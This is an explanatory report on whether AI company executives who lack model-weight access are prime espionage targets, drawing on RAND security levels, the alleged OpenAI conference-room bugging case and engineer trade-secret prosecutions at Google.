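# Company leaders without access to AI model weights as targets of espionage: vetting, executive protection and travel security

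## What a leader holds without access to the model weights

Planning to defend leading American AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, against espionage by foreign governments or their agents usually starts with the finished model, which is a file that someone could copy. Company leaders (chief executives, other senior executives and board members) may be unable to copy that file and still be worth years of effort to a foreign intelligence service, because of what they know, what they decide and what they can get other people to do.

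### Model weights and weight access

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) explained in a report on securing weights why thieves would want them so badly. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights avoids that expense, the data collection and research behind the model, and the company's restrictions and monitoring. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, the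 design that determines how the weights fit together. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and an expert might be able to infer it from them.

Weight access is the technical permission to read or copy the numbers that make up a model. People can use a model without it. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the model runs on a distant server and sends back only text. Most employees can do their jobs in much the same way.

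How many people need more than that depends on how strict the company is. RAND describes five levels of security. At the second, everyone on the relevant development team may have access. At the third, which aims to withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, RAND proposes that at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. With the quota RAND suggests for the limited channel, one gigabyte a month, a researcher would need about 83 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. RAND warns against relying on the full model size, since a compressed or partial copy might be enough for a thief. These are recommendations and don't show what any particular company does.

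A chief executive has no obvious place among the 100, the 50 or the 20. Under the security principle of least privilege, each account gets only the permissions its owner's work requires, and running a company does not require reading weights. A founder who still does research might keep access, and at a careless company many other people might too. But it would be odd for a well-run company to leave access on the chief executive's account, since she travels constantly and is well known to attackers.

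RAND's scheme requires several people to approve each copy of the weights, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, so an executive can approve a copy without being able to make one.

### Knowledge, decisions, relationships, identity

Leaders know much that no single engineer knows in full. The clearest public description of this knowledge comes from a criminal case in which prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, meetings there often covered proprietary research, technical progress, strategic decisions, dealings with governments and commercial relationships. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to AP's *Employee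 arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Prosecutors have not shown that any foreign service was involved. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that in November 2026 they said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage. Their list of meeting topics is still a useful guide to what leaders discuss. A foreign intelligence service that heard such meetings could tell its government how far the company had got, when the next model would arrive and what American officials had been asking. That government could then time its investments or diplomacy accordingly.

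Leaders also decide how well the company is protected. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work, according to one unnamed source in a Reuters investigation, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. People familiar with the company also told Reuters that employees had warned leaders for years and concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Whichever account is right, an executive at that level can change the company's defences with one reassignment. Of what leaders know about those defences, the most practical item for an intelligence service is the list of current security exceptions, which are approved departures from the company's own security rules. With its expiry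 dates, the list can show where defences are weaker and for how long.

Some of a leader's decisions are about which outsiders get inside access. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, while barring employees from sharing model architectures with them. Anthropic announced this arrangement publicly, but an intelligence service that learned of a similar plan months before its announcement could use that time to identify the outsiders about to receive access and approach them.

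A leader also has contacts among ministers, investors and large customers. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors say the engineer's phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet (a summary of a deal's main terms before the contract) for a "strategic partnership" with another company (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. Papers like that would show a rival bidder, or a government that wanted the same deal, what terms the company was prepared to accept.

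A service can also use the relationship itself, without stealing anything. RAND describes an investor who puts money into a company on innocent-looking terms and later promotes a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. The company may never realise what has happened. Only someone senior can agree to such a proposal, so a service might spend years on cultivation, which means gradually building a relationship with a person to gain information from them or influence over them.

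The last of the four is identity. People act on messages sent in a chief executive's name. An assistant who gets a message from her account on a Friday evening, asking for the board papers before a flight, will probably send them. The effect may be stronger outside the company, since a minister's office will open an attachment from her that it would delete from a stranger. An intelligence service that controlled her account could use it for spear-phishing, a deceptive message written for one chosen person to steal a login or infect a device. RAND's copying rule requires several approvals for a copy of the weights. Whoever controls the approving executive's account holds only one of them, so a single stolen identity should not be enough.

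### An invented week

Suppose the chief executive of a 1,500-person company has no access to its model weights. The company plans to release a new model in the spring. The calendar below is made up, and none of its meetings involve the weights.

| Calendar entry | What a foreign intelligence service could gain |
|---|---|
| Monday: research heads present test results for the new model | How good the model is and which month it will appear |
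| Tuesday: security budget, and a contractor's request to keep using its own laptops until March | The size of the security team, the name of the contractor, the date the gap closes |
| Wednesday morning: podcast interview | Almost nothing, since the interview will be public within days |
| Wednesday evening: dinner with a state-owned investment fund | How badly the company needs money, and a chance at cultivation |
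| Thursday morning: talks with her own government about dangerous capabilities | What officials know, what they fear and what they may soon require |
| Thursday afternoon: private talk with a senior researcher who is thinking of leaving | The name of an unhappy person who does have weight access |
| Friday to Sunday: trip abroad to negotiate power for a data centre with a minister | The terms she would accept, and two nights near her phone and laptop |

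Tuesday's meeting is less interesting than the dinner but may be more valuable to an intelligence service. RAND's third security level calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger, which for this company means 75. If she approves 40, anyone who hears the discussion learns roughly which class of attacker the company has decided not to prepare for. The contractor's laptops are an exception to the company's security rules, and a service that knows about them can attack the contractor instead of the company's own network.

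Only the Thursday afternoon entry leads back to the weights. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for and can fit their story to the target's beliefs. For example, someone posing as a campaigner for openness may approach a researcher who thinks the company is too secretive. The intelligence service doesn't know in advance which researcher to approach or what their grievance is, but the chief executive knows both.

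The calendar entries are also more valuable together. A minister who knows Monday's results and Wednesday's finances will know on Friday how urgently his visitor needs electricity. The calendar is therefore worth stealing even when every room is secure. According to AP, the complaint against the OpenAI engineer alleges that he used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. A court filing cited by NDTV also alleges that he searched for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for the officials likely to meet Saudi ministers. If true, these allegations show that one employee was interested in leaders' schedules, but they are weak evidence about what governments look for.

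### Vetting, clearance, protection and travel security

Vetting is an inquiry into a person's background, finances, conduct and foreign ties to judge whether to trust them. Employers and governments can both vet people, but governments can search records that employers are not allowed to see.

A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may receive classified information. Someone can therefore run an AI company without one if the company does no classified work.

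Executive protection is a company's programme to guard a leader and the leader's home, family, devices and meeting places. The company assumes the leader is loyal and watches for other people who might follow, record, rob or threaten them.

A travel security programme sets rules and provides support before, during and after a trip, covering devices, contacts, lodging and debriefing. It is needed because the company's physical security does not protect travellers away from its premises. RAND notes that states often get into travellers' devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and capable attackers can do so in hotel rooms.

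### Two disputes

People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether leaders are prime targets. The main argument that they are is that one person has all four of the holdings above. The argument against is that engineers can steal secrets without access to a leader's information. According to the US Department of Justice, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets in January 2026, and he did not need a chief executive's schedule to commit those crimes.

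Much of this disagreement is about what foreign intelligence services want. A service that wants to run a model needs the weights, and a leader without access to them is an indirect route to them. A service that wants to build a comparable model needs algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpsed screen. Engineers, however, generally know them in more usable detail than the person who runs the company. The leader is hard to replace as a target when a service wants to learn the company's intentions, bargain with it or influence its decisions. Governments do not publish their collection priorities, so each side has to argue from cases and incentives.

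The other dispute is over whether vetting leaders defends them better than protecting them. Current proposals mostly tie vetting to access. RAND recommends background checks for all employees, with extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, likewise calls for vetting adapted to "access to sensitive AI capabilities". Under either proposal, a chief executive who has given up her weight access, as good practice suggests she should, could escape the closer scrutiny. Supporters of government vetting want to close that gap. Opponents answer that no inquiry into her finances will find a recorder behind a television or an implant in her phone, and that a government that can fail a leader in vetting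 has a say in who runs a private company.

Protection and vetting overlap. Gekker and colleagues also want governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, which would protect a leader by warning her. But someone at the company has to be allowed to read it, which normally requires a security clearance and therefore vetting.

The two camps disagree most about where the failure will come from. Vetting helps if the leader is already compromised, for example by debts or a concealed foreign tie, while protection helps if she is loyal and someone robs her. Neither measure handles the honest executive who, after three years of pleasant dinners with people from a foreign fund, has come to find the fund's requests reasonable. Vetting when she was appointed would have found nothing, and her bodyguards let the fund's people in because she invited them.

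## The view that leaders are prime targets

People who hold this view need not claim that a chief executive is worth more to a spy than an engineer. Their claim is that a foreign intelligence service, listing the people at an AI company who deserve years of effort, would put the leaders near the top even if none of them could open a file of weights. The argument has five premises:

1. Leaders know things that a foreign government would pay a lot to learn, and they know them whether or not they have weight access.
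2. Leaders decide how well the company defends itself, so a service that can predict or influence those decisions makes its other thefts easier.
3. Leaders' public role makes them easy to find and gives strangers good reasons to approach them.
4. Subordinates find it hard to challenge a leader, so a compromise at the top is likely to last.
5. An intelligence service chooses its targets by what it expects to gain, less what the attempt costs and what it risks if someone catches it.

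If all five are true, such a service will try leaders without weight access early.

An intelligence service could gain knowledge from a leader or influence over decisions, and either might be enough to make her a target. Showing that no foreigner could ever sway a chief executive's security budget would not refute the argument, because listening to her might still be worthwhile. Her public role makes her easier to approach. Her subordinates' reluctance to question her affects how long the gains continue, which can matter more than how large they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service values an engineer's reports at 10 units a month and a leader's at 2. The service collects 30 units if the company catches the engineer after three months, but 48 from the leader if nobody questions her for two years.

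The case for targeting leaders is weaker if an engineer can copy the weights. An intelligence service needs them only once, so it may not care much whether someone catches the engineer the following week. A leader's information, by contrast, goes out of date. A release date is useless after the release, and so is a negotiating position once both sides have signed. The view that leaders are prime targets is therefore most convincing for a service that wants to follow a company for years rather than take a single model.

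"Compromise" also covers very different events. An intelligence service can overhear a leader without her knowledge, take over her accounts, or persuade her to work for it. Overhearing her takes only a microphone and somebody to place it. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer placed one in September 2026, though they have not alleged that he did it for a service.

### The recorder in the conference room

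On 30 September 2026, a specialist team searching an executive conference room in one of OpenAI's San Francisco buildings for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder plugged into the back of the television. According to OpenAI's statement in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), the company used its own AI models to examine the device and identify the employee who had planted it. OpenAI then contacted the FBI.

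The employee was Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had joined the company as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he planted the recorder around 28 September. The department also says cameras showed him near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join the meetings there.

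On 5 October, five days after the discovery, he allegedly went into the room and seemed to look behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the government's account, also reports allegations that he left a bag unattended in another room that day, and that security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder like the first. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The company had already withdrawn his access in stages, agreeing the timing with the FBI.

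Much of what is public about his interest in leaders comes from a memorandum that prosecutors filed on 18 October to keep him in custody. According to CBS News, they alleged that he had used AI tools to identify the meeting rooms that executives, government officials and business partners used. Executives had met government officials in the bugged room around the time he installed the recorder. His phone allegedly held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other meeting rooms. Prosecutors also cited notes suggesting that he meant to collect the devices before leaving the company.

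Besides searching for information about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who would meet Saudi ministers, Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The Financial Times described these court documents, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed its report in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. Ministry officials visited OpenAI's offices on 9 September. Alfozan allegedly looked for information about the visit and later tried to learn the reason for it, including from internal Slack messages. Prosecutors also allege that he was in touch with the ministry in August and September, and with the minister himself, Abdullah Alswaha. The minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San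 Francisco that month.

Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan also exchanged WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and urged him to join it, writing that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly agreed but said he would not leave until his shares vested. OpenAI had granted him $2.2 million in equity on top of a $385,000 salary.

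He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby left the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that his lawyer disputes that he was fleeing and points to a US citizenship interview on 6 November. He had also arranged two months of parental leave from October. The interview and the leave would both fit a long family visit, though people making such visits usually buy a return ticket.

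Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any bond he set, and Tse asked whether that would hold at $10 million, then compared the offer to a blank cheque, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The 27 October indictment charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

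Prosecutors presented more evidence in November, but the charge did not change. Early in the month another judge, Vince Chhabria, questioned whether Alfozan should remain in custody unless the government disclosed evidence of something more serious. On 23 November prosecutors replied that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI throughout September. The Straits Times reported that he appeared to have sorted the files by date and renamed them by content, and that he had AI-generated transcripts of some. He had apparently uploaded at least some of the files to Dropbox, an online storage service. Antena 3 reported that the recordings totalled more than 160 hours and that at least one was of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

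If Alfozan planted the recorder behind the television on about 28 September and the search team found it on the 30th, it was there for two or three days. The conversations from earlier in the month must then have been recorded during an earlier placement or by another device. So if prosecutors are right, someone was recording inside OpenAI for weeks before a search found anything.

On 24 November, Tse granted bail on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he told the court. The prosecutor, Nick Parker, maintained that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

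### Eavesdropping and espionage

Somebody almost certainly recorded meetings at OpenAI, since the company found a recorder and prosecutors have described the files. Prosecutors allege that it was Alfozan, but no jury has heard the case. His lawyers have called him an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, which sounds more like an explanation of the recorder than a denial that it was his.

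Prosecutors have not alleged that a state directed Alfozan. In the October memorandum, they left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* reports that CNBC reviewed the same filing and found no statement on whether the Saudi royal had told him to record anything. In November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign government's agent. This seems to conflict with Parker's remark about trade-secret material a few days later. The two statements are compatible if having such material on a computer falls short of stealing it, and the investigation is still open. Alfozan's lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

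American prosecutors allege that a state directed a suspect when they think they can prove it. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* accused three men of acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia by passing on information about Twitter users. A court found one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty in 2022. Another left the country before prosecutors could charge him, and they cited his departure when they opposed bail for Alfozan. They have not brought a similar charge against Alfozan, though they have had his computer and phone for more than a month.

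Senior officials spoke more freely than the prosecutors. In a US Department of Justice release on the day the court unsealed the eavesdropping complaint, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. His statement is good evidence of the FBI's concerns, but it is no evidence of what Alfozan was doing.

OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover spoken information, and it came almost six weeks before prosecutors described the recordings in court.

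### How much a leader's conversations are worth

If the allegations are true, an engineer who already worked inside OpenAI, with a good salary and access to the company's internal tools, risked prison to hear what people said in a room he was not allowed to enter. He also allegedly named the recordings by their contents and had some of them transcribed, which suggests he thought they were valuable.

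The engineer worked on a product team and may have had no way of reaching the weights, so the recorder may show what he could get rather than what he most wanted. This supports the view that leaders are prime targets about as much as it weakens it. If a company guards its weights well, anyone who wants its secrets will look for the next best source, which in this case was allegedly a television in the room where executives met.

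A harder problem is that the information may have been valuable to him but not to a state. If he planned to join a Saudi AI initiative, knowing what OpenAI's executives thought about partnerships could have helped his career even if no intelligence officer had asked for it. But if the information would have made him more useful to a government's AI initiative, the people running it would presumably have wanted it too. His interest is therefore reasonable but not conclusive evidence of a state's interest.

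The visit of 9 September is a good example of what a government might want to learn. The Saudi officials heard what OpenAI chose to tell them. After the officials left, executives might have privately discussed how badly they needed a deal and what they would concede. The internal messages Alfozan allegedly looked for could have contained that discussion. In the filings as reported, prosecutors have not alleged that the ministry asked him to look or that he passed anything on to it. Any other government negotiating with the company would have the same reason to want to know what its executives said in private, and so would a rival of that government.

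Public cases are also a skewed sample of espionage against leaders. A search team can find a recorder hidden behind a television, and operations like that are the kind that end in court. A service that read a chief executive's messages remotely would leave no device to find, and the company might never find out. One crude case is therefore weak evidence of how often foreign services listen to AI executives, but it does make it hard to argue that nobody would try.

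### Who decides how much security to buy

The best evidence that leaders determine how well a company defends itself is Reuters' November 2026 reporting on the staff warnings at OpenAI and the reassignment of engineers that August. The sources are unnamed, and employees whose requests management turned down may remember the refusals as more reckless than they were. Still, staff thought years of warnings had little effect, and then a large change came when one executive ordered it. This is what one would expect if leaders set the priority.

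If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI's leaders put speed first because they were racing other companies, not because a spy had influenced them. The reporting may even weaken the idea that an intelligence service would try to influence them, since it would have little reason to spend years cultivating an executive to underspend on security if competition makes her do so anyway. The service would gain more from knowing where the gaps were than from creating new ones, and it could learn that from the executive or from the employees who had written the warnings.

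No public case shows that a foreign service persuaded an AI company's leader to cut a security budget or approve a security exception, so this half of the argument about decisions rests on incentives. Leaders can weaken a company's defences, and a hostile service would like them to. The allegations at Nvidia, from the same autumn, are more relevant to whether anyone can cultivate a leader at all.

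However, the lack of a case is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a foreign friend persuades a chief executive to reject a security budget, the file will contain the same request and refusal as if she had rejected it to save money. An investigator would need evidence of the friend's role, such as messages, payments or instructions from an intelligence service, to tell the difference. A service that had succeeded would also have a strong incentive to keep its requests small and justify them on commercial grounds.

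### Finding a leader and approaching her

In May 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon joined President Trump on a trip to Saudi Arabia, where they announced a series of AI investments. In *Why top tech CEOs joined Trump on his trip to Saudi Arabia*, Allyn (2025) reported that the companies wanted money, and that the kingdom could also offer land for data centres, free energy and very little regulation. The Saudi government, in turn, wanted new industries to reduce its dependence on oil. A Saudi official hoping to meet an American AI executive that week would not have needed to steal her calendar to find her. He would also have had an honest reason to meet her again, which makes it hard to distinguish cultivating her as a source from doing ordinary business.

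Leaders' homes are easy to find too. Prosecutors in San Francisco charged a 20-year-old man with attempting to kill OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and a security guard by throwing an incendiary device at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026. According to 2 News' *OpenAI Fire Arrest* (2026), court documents describe the man as an opponent of AI who had a list of other AI executives. Nobody has accused him of spying, but if a 20-year-old could find the house and draw up such a list, an intelligence service could too.

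A leader can be easy to find but hard to recruit. A chief executive has assistants, lawyers and often guards around her, and she may already be too rich for a bribe to interest her. In the OpenAI case, the person a Saudi royal allegedly courted was the engineer. The royal allegedly used WhatsApp messages, an appeal to national loyalty and the prospect of a job. He needed no state visit or introduction through a ministry, and an intelligence service could approach any employee with a phone in the same way.

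How much a leader's public role matters depends on what the intelligence service is planning. An investment proposal has to go to a leader, who expects such proposals. A secret offer of money is probably safer to make to an employee, since fewer people are watching and a refusal would attract less attention.

The argument also assumes that an intelligence service compares possible targets and selects the best one. Sometimes it may take whoever is available. If an employee offers it recordings of executive meetings, the service gets the leaders' information without having chosen or pursued the leaders, because the employee has already done the work and taken the risk.

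### Challenging a leader

Alfozan was easy to suspect. Cameras showed him near a room he was not authorized to enter. Security staff could open the bag he had left behind, and the company could reduce his access without asking anyone who reported to him.

Suppose instead that the chief executive had planted the recorder. The cameras would have shown her outside her own conference room, where she had every right to be. A guard who found her bag would probably have taken it to her assistant unopened. If he had looked inside, he would have had to decide whom to tell in a company where almost everyone works for her. A chief executive has no need to bug her own meetings, but the same difficulty arises if she forwards a confidential paper to an investor or asks for a contractor's exception to be extended.

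This is a thought experiment, and the OpenAI case does not test it directly, because prosecutors have not alleged that anyone compromised one of the company's leaders. The staff warnings are more relevant. According to Reuters' sources, employees challenged their leaders over security policy and felt that it made little difference. Telling the board that the chief executive may be helping a foreign government takes much more nerve than complaining about policy, because an employee who is wrong about the chief executive's loyalty will probably lose their job.

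How serious this is varies by company. A head of security who reports to the board, and who may inspect executives' devices on the same terms as engineers', can ask questions that an executive's assistant cannot. If the head of security reports only to the chief executive, an employee with doubts about the chief executive can raise them inside the company only with the directors, whom most employees have never met.

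## The view that engineers and systems matter more

People who think engineers and systems matter more accept that a foreign intelligence service would like to hear a chief executive's meetings. But they think a state gains far more from weights, code and algorithmic insights, which engineers and machines hold, and that a security team short of money and people should guard those first. They would start by limiting what the chief executive could give away, which a company can do even if its staff would hesitate to investigate her.

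In RAND's 2026 report on protecting algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, over a year, so a state that cannot buy enough advanced chips could gain as much from a year's worth of stolen techniques as from nearly tripling its supply. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but that model will go out of date, while the techniques can be reused in later models. A thief does need chips, data and engineers to use a training method, but large states have at least some of each, and a thief without them could sell the method to someone who has them.

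Securing systems also guards against the compromise of many employees at once, whereas a bodyguard protects one person. The second security level in RAND's 2024 report on weights requires that weights stay on servers and off laptops. At a company that follows this rule, nobody can get the weights from a stolen laptop, whether it belongs to an intern or the chief executive.

Many attackers don't need to target a company leader. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees or tampered-with software from outside suppliers.

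### Ranking attackers and defences

This approach comes from RAND's 2024 report, which sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes.

| Class | Who carries out the operation | Time and budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
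| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, with a state's help | A year, up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public | Years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

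Each class has a matching security level. A company at level 4 should be able to stop most class 4 operations, which the leading states can run more than 100 times a year. RAND is less confident about level 5, saying only that one could plausibly claim to stop most class 5 operations.

Insiders have far less money than a criminal group, but they are in class 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against such a group. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team.

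Planners using this method start with something worth stealing, choose an attacker and work out which defences would stop that attacker. How much a person matters then depends on what they can access. A chief executive without access to the weights hardly needs to appear in a plan to protect them, except as one of the people who approve copies.

### Compartmentalization

A company can keep its weights in a few places, but its algorithmic insights are also in notebooks, chat messages, slides and people's memories. The July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the five levels to cover these insights. It lists 44 ways to steal them, 38 of which are carried over from the report on weights. Five of the six new ones target people or the places where they work: drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, exploiting former employees, watching or listening from outside a building,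 planting devices inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

The report's central principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing information into separately guarded parts and giving each person only the parts their work requires. A single theft or disloyal employee then exposes only one part.

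Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company where one team has found a way to train models with much less computing power than competitors. Dr. Chen, on another team, needs to know how well the method works with different training data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, the other team's lead gives her a summary. At level 3, each team's information has its own codeword, and a researcher cleared for the method writes a summary that leaves out how it works. Monitoring software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams.

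At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them, cannot work remotely and may have to live on site. The experts mostly agreed that protection at this level would be very costly but necessary against the strongest attackers. They disagreed about whether a company's insights are worth the disruption.

The experts also rated human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and getting people to talk, as the most serious threat. This is a reason not to spend the whole budget on servers, but it gives little reason to guard leaders first, since a major worry was employees who let something slip in casual conversation or at a conference. The evidence is also fairly thin. Twenty experts took part, three of them specialists in human intelligence attacks, and they judged what was feasible without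 counting actual cases.

The report weakens the idea that only engineers hold insights, because it includes executives among the people who carry critical knowledge in their heads. It also mentions executive spaces among the places where a spy might hide a recording device, as someone allegedly did at OpenAI.

### What engineers have taken

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The trade secrets in them concerned Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models, but did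 not include a model's weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be at the office.

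The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, but on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on the espionage counts. Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, and Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", but nothing at the trial indicated that his colleagues in China were affiliated with that government.

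The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors can appeal against the acquittal, but before the sentencing they had not said whether they would, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

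The judge's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Mint reports that he called it "systematic" and "brazen" at the sentencing. If the August description is more accurate, the case is an even stronger argument for guarding systems, because a clumsy thief kept taking files for about a year.

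In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three more engineers, all from Iran: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Samaneh was a hardware engineer at Google, and Soroor was an intern there. Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* reports that, according to prosecutors, Samaneh transferred about 300 files between August 2021 and July 2023, and Soroor copied internal documents onto a USB drive. Khosravi had access to sensitive information about Snapdragon phone chips at another company, which The Hacker News' *Former Google Engineers Indicted Over Trade Secret Transfers to Iran* (2026) identifies as Qualcomm. The same article says the Google secrets concerned the processor in its Pixel phones, so the case involves a leading AI company but not its AI models.

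Google's security systems eventually detected Samaneh's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, she then signed an affidavit denying that she had shared anything confidential outside the company. She and Khosravi allegedly spent months taking photographs of hundreds of computer screens showing both companies' confidential information. She allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, and allegedly opened them on one of her devices there. Software that monitors file transfers does not detect photographs taken of a screen with a phone.

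The charges are conspiracy, trade-secret theft and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage. All three defendants have pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV's *3 Iranian Techies Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From US Companies*, and a judge released them on bond in March.

If prosecutors prove the Ghandali case, it will be a second example, after Ding's, of engineers taking technical secrets without a leader's help. But no court has found that a state directed any of these people, so the cases, like the OpenAI case, are limited evidence of what foreign intelligence services want.

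Engineers are also over-represented in prosecutions, because copying trade-secret files leaves logs and is plainly a crime. A chief executive who tells a dinner companion how badly her company needs electricity has probably broken no law.

### Telling a leader less

If engineers can work from summaries, a chief executive can too. Some supporters of this view would go further and say that a company can keep secrets from its leader instead of guarding or vetting her, because spies can get less from her if she is told less. Whether that works depends on what she needs to know to do her job. The examples below are illustrative.

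| Decision | What she needs to know | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay for a large training run | The cost, the expected results and how confident the researchers are | The training method and the code |
| When to release a model | Test results and serious risks | The exact inputs that make the model misbehave |
| How much to spend on security | Which attackers the company can stop, and its main weaknesses | Which machines have the weaknesses |
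| Whether to extend a security exception | The risk, the end date and who is responsible | How an attacker would exploit it |
| What to offer a foreign minister for electricity | The company's finances and the worst terms it would accept | Research that has no bearing on the deal |

A leader's work mostly requires knowledge of strategy, so the information the company can withhold from her is mostly technical. Compartmentalization could therefore keep her from learning much of what this side of the dispute considers most valuable, but she would still know most of the plans and negotiating positions that the other side thinks make her a target.

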